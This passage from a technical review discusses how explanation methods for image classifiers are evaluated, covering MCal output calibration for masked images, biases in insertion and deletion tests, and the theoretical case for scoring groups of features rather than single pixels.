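Their method, MCal, replaces the network's list $z$ of raw class scores with $Wz + b$. It chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the complete image. This is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The number of values to fit grows from six for two classes to about a million for 1,000 classes, so the researchers suggest a simpler correction for large numbers of classes that rescales each class separately. They also recommend fitting a separate correction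 for each fraction of the input that the explainer hides, because the bias varies with that fraction.

On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the model corrected with MCal did better on a sufficiency test, which measures how well the top-ranked features alone preserve the model's original confidence. But MCal trains the model to preserve its original prediction on masked images, so the result could improve even if the feature ranking stayed the same.

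The training target is also questionable when the mask covers the tumour, because MCal still pushes the output towards "tumour" even though "healthy" may be a reasonable answer. MCal uses only the class scores, so it cannot distinguish a scan whose tumour is hidden from one the network misclassified because of the black patches. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs. Their correction is most plausible where masking shifts most outputs in the same direction, as it does towards "healthy" here. It cannot recover evidence that the class scores don't reflect.

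### What insertion and deletion leave out

Insertion and deletion tests usually mask the input the same way the explainer does. Rashid and colleagues, for example, define both curves with the same value function that ShapBPT uses to calculate its scores. Their tests check an explanation against the model's response to masked images, though they describe them as checking whether it is consistent with the model's behaviour.

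Suppose greying out a patch of plain sky lowers the probability of "goldfish" by 0.3 because the grey shape resembles a jigsaw piece. The explainer gives the sky a score of 0.3. The deletion test then greys out the sky early, the probability falls by 0.3, and the explanation appears right. Testing with a different fill could expose this error, but the new fill may cause its own errors.

Many tests also remove the explainer's own regions one by one, which makes scores from different segmentations hard to compare. Suppose an image has $k$ equal regions and the model uses only one of them. The best possible explanation ranks this region first. If straight lines connect the points on the deletion and insertion curves, its deletion area is $1/(2k)$ and its insertion area is $1 - 1/(2k)$.

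| Regions | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.969 |
| 64 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

All three rankings are perfect, but finer regions give better results because each step removes less of the image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* has this problem when it compares text boxes with superpixels, because it tests each segmentation on its own regions.

Removing single pixels puts all methods on the same scale, but it can change which method scores best. You et al. ran deletion tests on ImageNet, removing either single pixels or groups, and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. With single pixels, SHAP scored 0.30 and their own method 0.39. With groups, SHAP stayed at 0.30 and their method improved to 0.28. They also note that deletion favours models that rely on few features, because the probability then falls quickly.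 A model that can recognise a fish from either its head or its tail will have a worse deletion score, even with a perfect explanation.

### Outlines, preferences and known rules

Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not use the whole of an outlined object, but argue that overlap scores are still fair because they apply to all methods equally. However, the scores still favour methods whose regions follow colour edges, because these methods tend to produce good outlines whatever the network uses. One way to check for this bias is to apply the method to a network with random weights. If the resulting heatmaps overlap the objects almost as well as the trained network's, the overlap comes mainly from the segmentation.

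Networks can also use a lot of background when they are right. In the 2025 experiments by You and colleagues, objects made up 64.9% of the groups behind correct predictions and 57.3% of those behind incorrect ones. About a third of the evidence for correct predictions lay outside the object, and a heatmap that traced the object perfectly would have left it out.

Studies of which explanations people prefer cannot establish which parts of the input the model used either. People may even find a map that leaves out the model's reliance on the background more convincing than an accurate one.

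Models with known rules avoid this uncertainty. The hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small trained network. But the pixels interact only when the network converts the colour counts to probabilities, so testing on it reveals less about the complex interactions that make merged and summed scores differ.

A small error in the fill colour also changed a test result on the same network. Occlusion, which hides one part of an image at a time, passed the researchers' test when the fill was the true background colour, a very dark grey with a brightness of 20 out of 255, but failed when the fill was black. Nobody knows the correct fill colour for a deployed network.

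Zhang and colleagues note that a method that fails on their network is unreliable for at least one model, but a method that passes may still fail on others. They did not test transformers.

Results from their network also suggest that Sensitivity-N is a more robust test than insertion or deletion. It hides random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of the hidden pixels' scores. Its ranking of explanation methods had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct ranking, which fell to 0.65 when the network reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. In that case, the correlation for insertion fell almost to zero.

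### The case for scoring groups

So far, grouping has looked like a compromise that saves model runs but loses detail. You and colleagues argue that scores for groups can describe some models better than scores for single features. They start with the error of a deletion test. If features in a set $S$ have scores $\alpha_i$, the error is

$$\Bigl|\,f(x) - f(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\,\Bigr|,$$

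where $x_{\neg S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. The total deletion error adds this up over every possible set. The insertion error is similar, but starts from an input of zeros and reveals $S$.

Their main example is a model that outputs 1 if all $d$ features are present and 0 otherwise. For up to 20 features, they calculated the smallest total deletion error that any set of feature scores can achieve and found that it grows roughly as $e^{0.664d - 1.159}$. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues beyond 20 features.

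For Shapley values, the total error can be calculated without a conjecture. Each feature scores $1/d$, so the errors add up to exactly $2^{d-1} - 1$ for any $d$. With 20 features, this is 524,287. The smallest possible total is 184,755, which results from giving each feature a score of 0.1. Those scores add up to 2, twice the output being explained, so the scores that minimize the total error violate efficiency.

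The exponential growth is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the number of sets doubles with every feature. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 sets, so the smallest average error is about 0.18 per set, compared with 0.5 for Shapley values.

Insertion errors, however, can be low even when an explanation gives every feature a score of zero. In the same model, such an explanation has a total insertion error of only 1, because the output is zero for every set except the complete one. You et al. therefore use a second model for insertion, which adds two products that share a third of the features. In their calculations, which go up to 20 features, the smallest total error again grows exponentially. But with 18 features, scores of zero still give a total error of only 128 across 262,144 sets.

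Grouping features can eliminate both insertion and deletion errors. A group's score counts in an insertion test only if all its members are visible, and the group loses its whole score in a deletion test if any member is removed. You et al. prove that a polynomial model whose terms involve $m$ different sets of features needs at most $m$ groups for zero error in every test.

In the earlier goldfish picture, the four Harsanyi dividends, or interaction scores, are enough to reproduce the model's output: 0.2 for the head, 0.1 for the tail, 0.2 for the head and tail together, and 0.3 for all three regions. When only the head and tail are visible, the first three scores apply and add up to 0.5, which is the correct output.

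The theorem does not cover ordinary superpixels or patches. Its groups can overlap (the head is in three of them here), whereas each pixel in a Shapley game belongs to only one player. If the fish and the water are the only players, their scores are 0.65 and 0.15, but the model outputs 0.5 for the fish alone and 0 for the water alone, so each score is 0.15 too high. The average error over the four coalitions is 0.075, compared with 0.16 for the three separate regions. The error is lower partly because no coalition now splits the fish.

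A disjoint group removes the error only if every interaction involving its features lies entirely inside it. This is a reason to group features that the model uses together, but a segmentation based on colour may separate them. The theorem also does not guarantee less computation in general, because a model with $n$ features can have up to $2^n - 1$ terms.

Weiqiu You and colleagues built a classifier that makes its predictions from groups of patches. One attention layer selects the groups, an existing network processes each group separately, and another attention layer assigns the weights. The prediction is the weighted sum of the groups' outputs, so their contributions add up to it exactly. In the 2023 experiments, the classifier was 88.8% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 91.6% for the original transformer. The later version ran the network 20 times per image, once for each group, although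 five groups performed about as well. Using only two groups raised the error rate by six percentage points.

The explanation is exact for the new classifier, but it does not explain the original one. It also does not explain the network that processes each group. If a single patch determines a group's output, the group's contribution will not show which patch.
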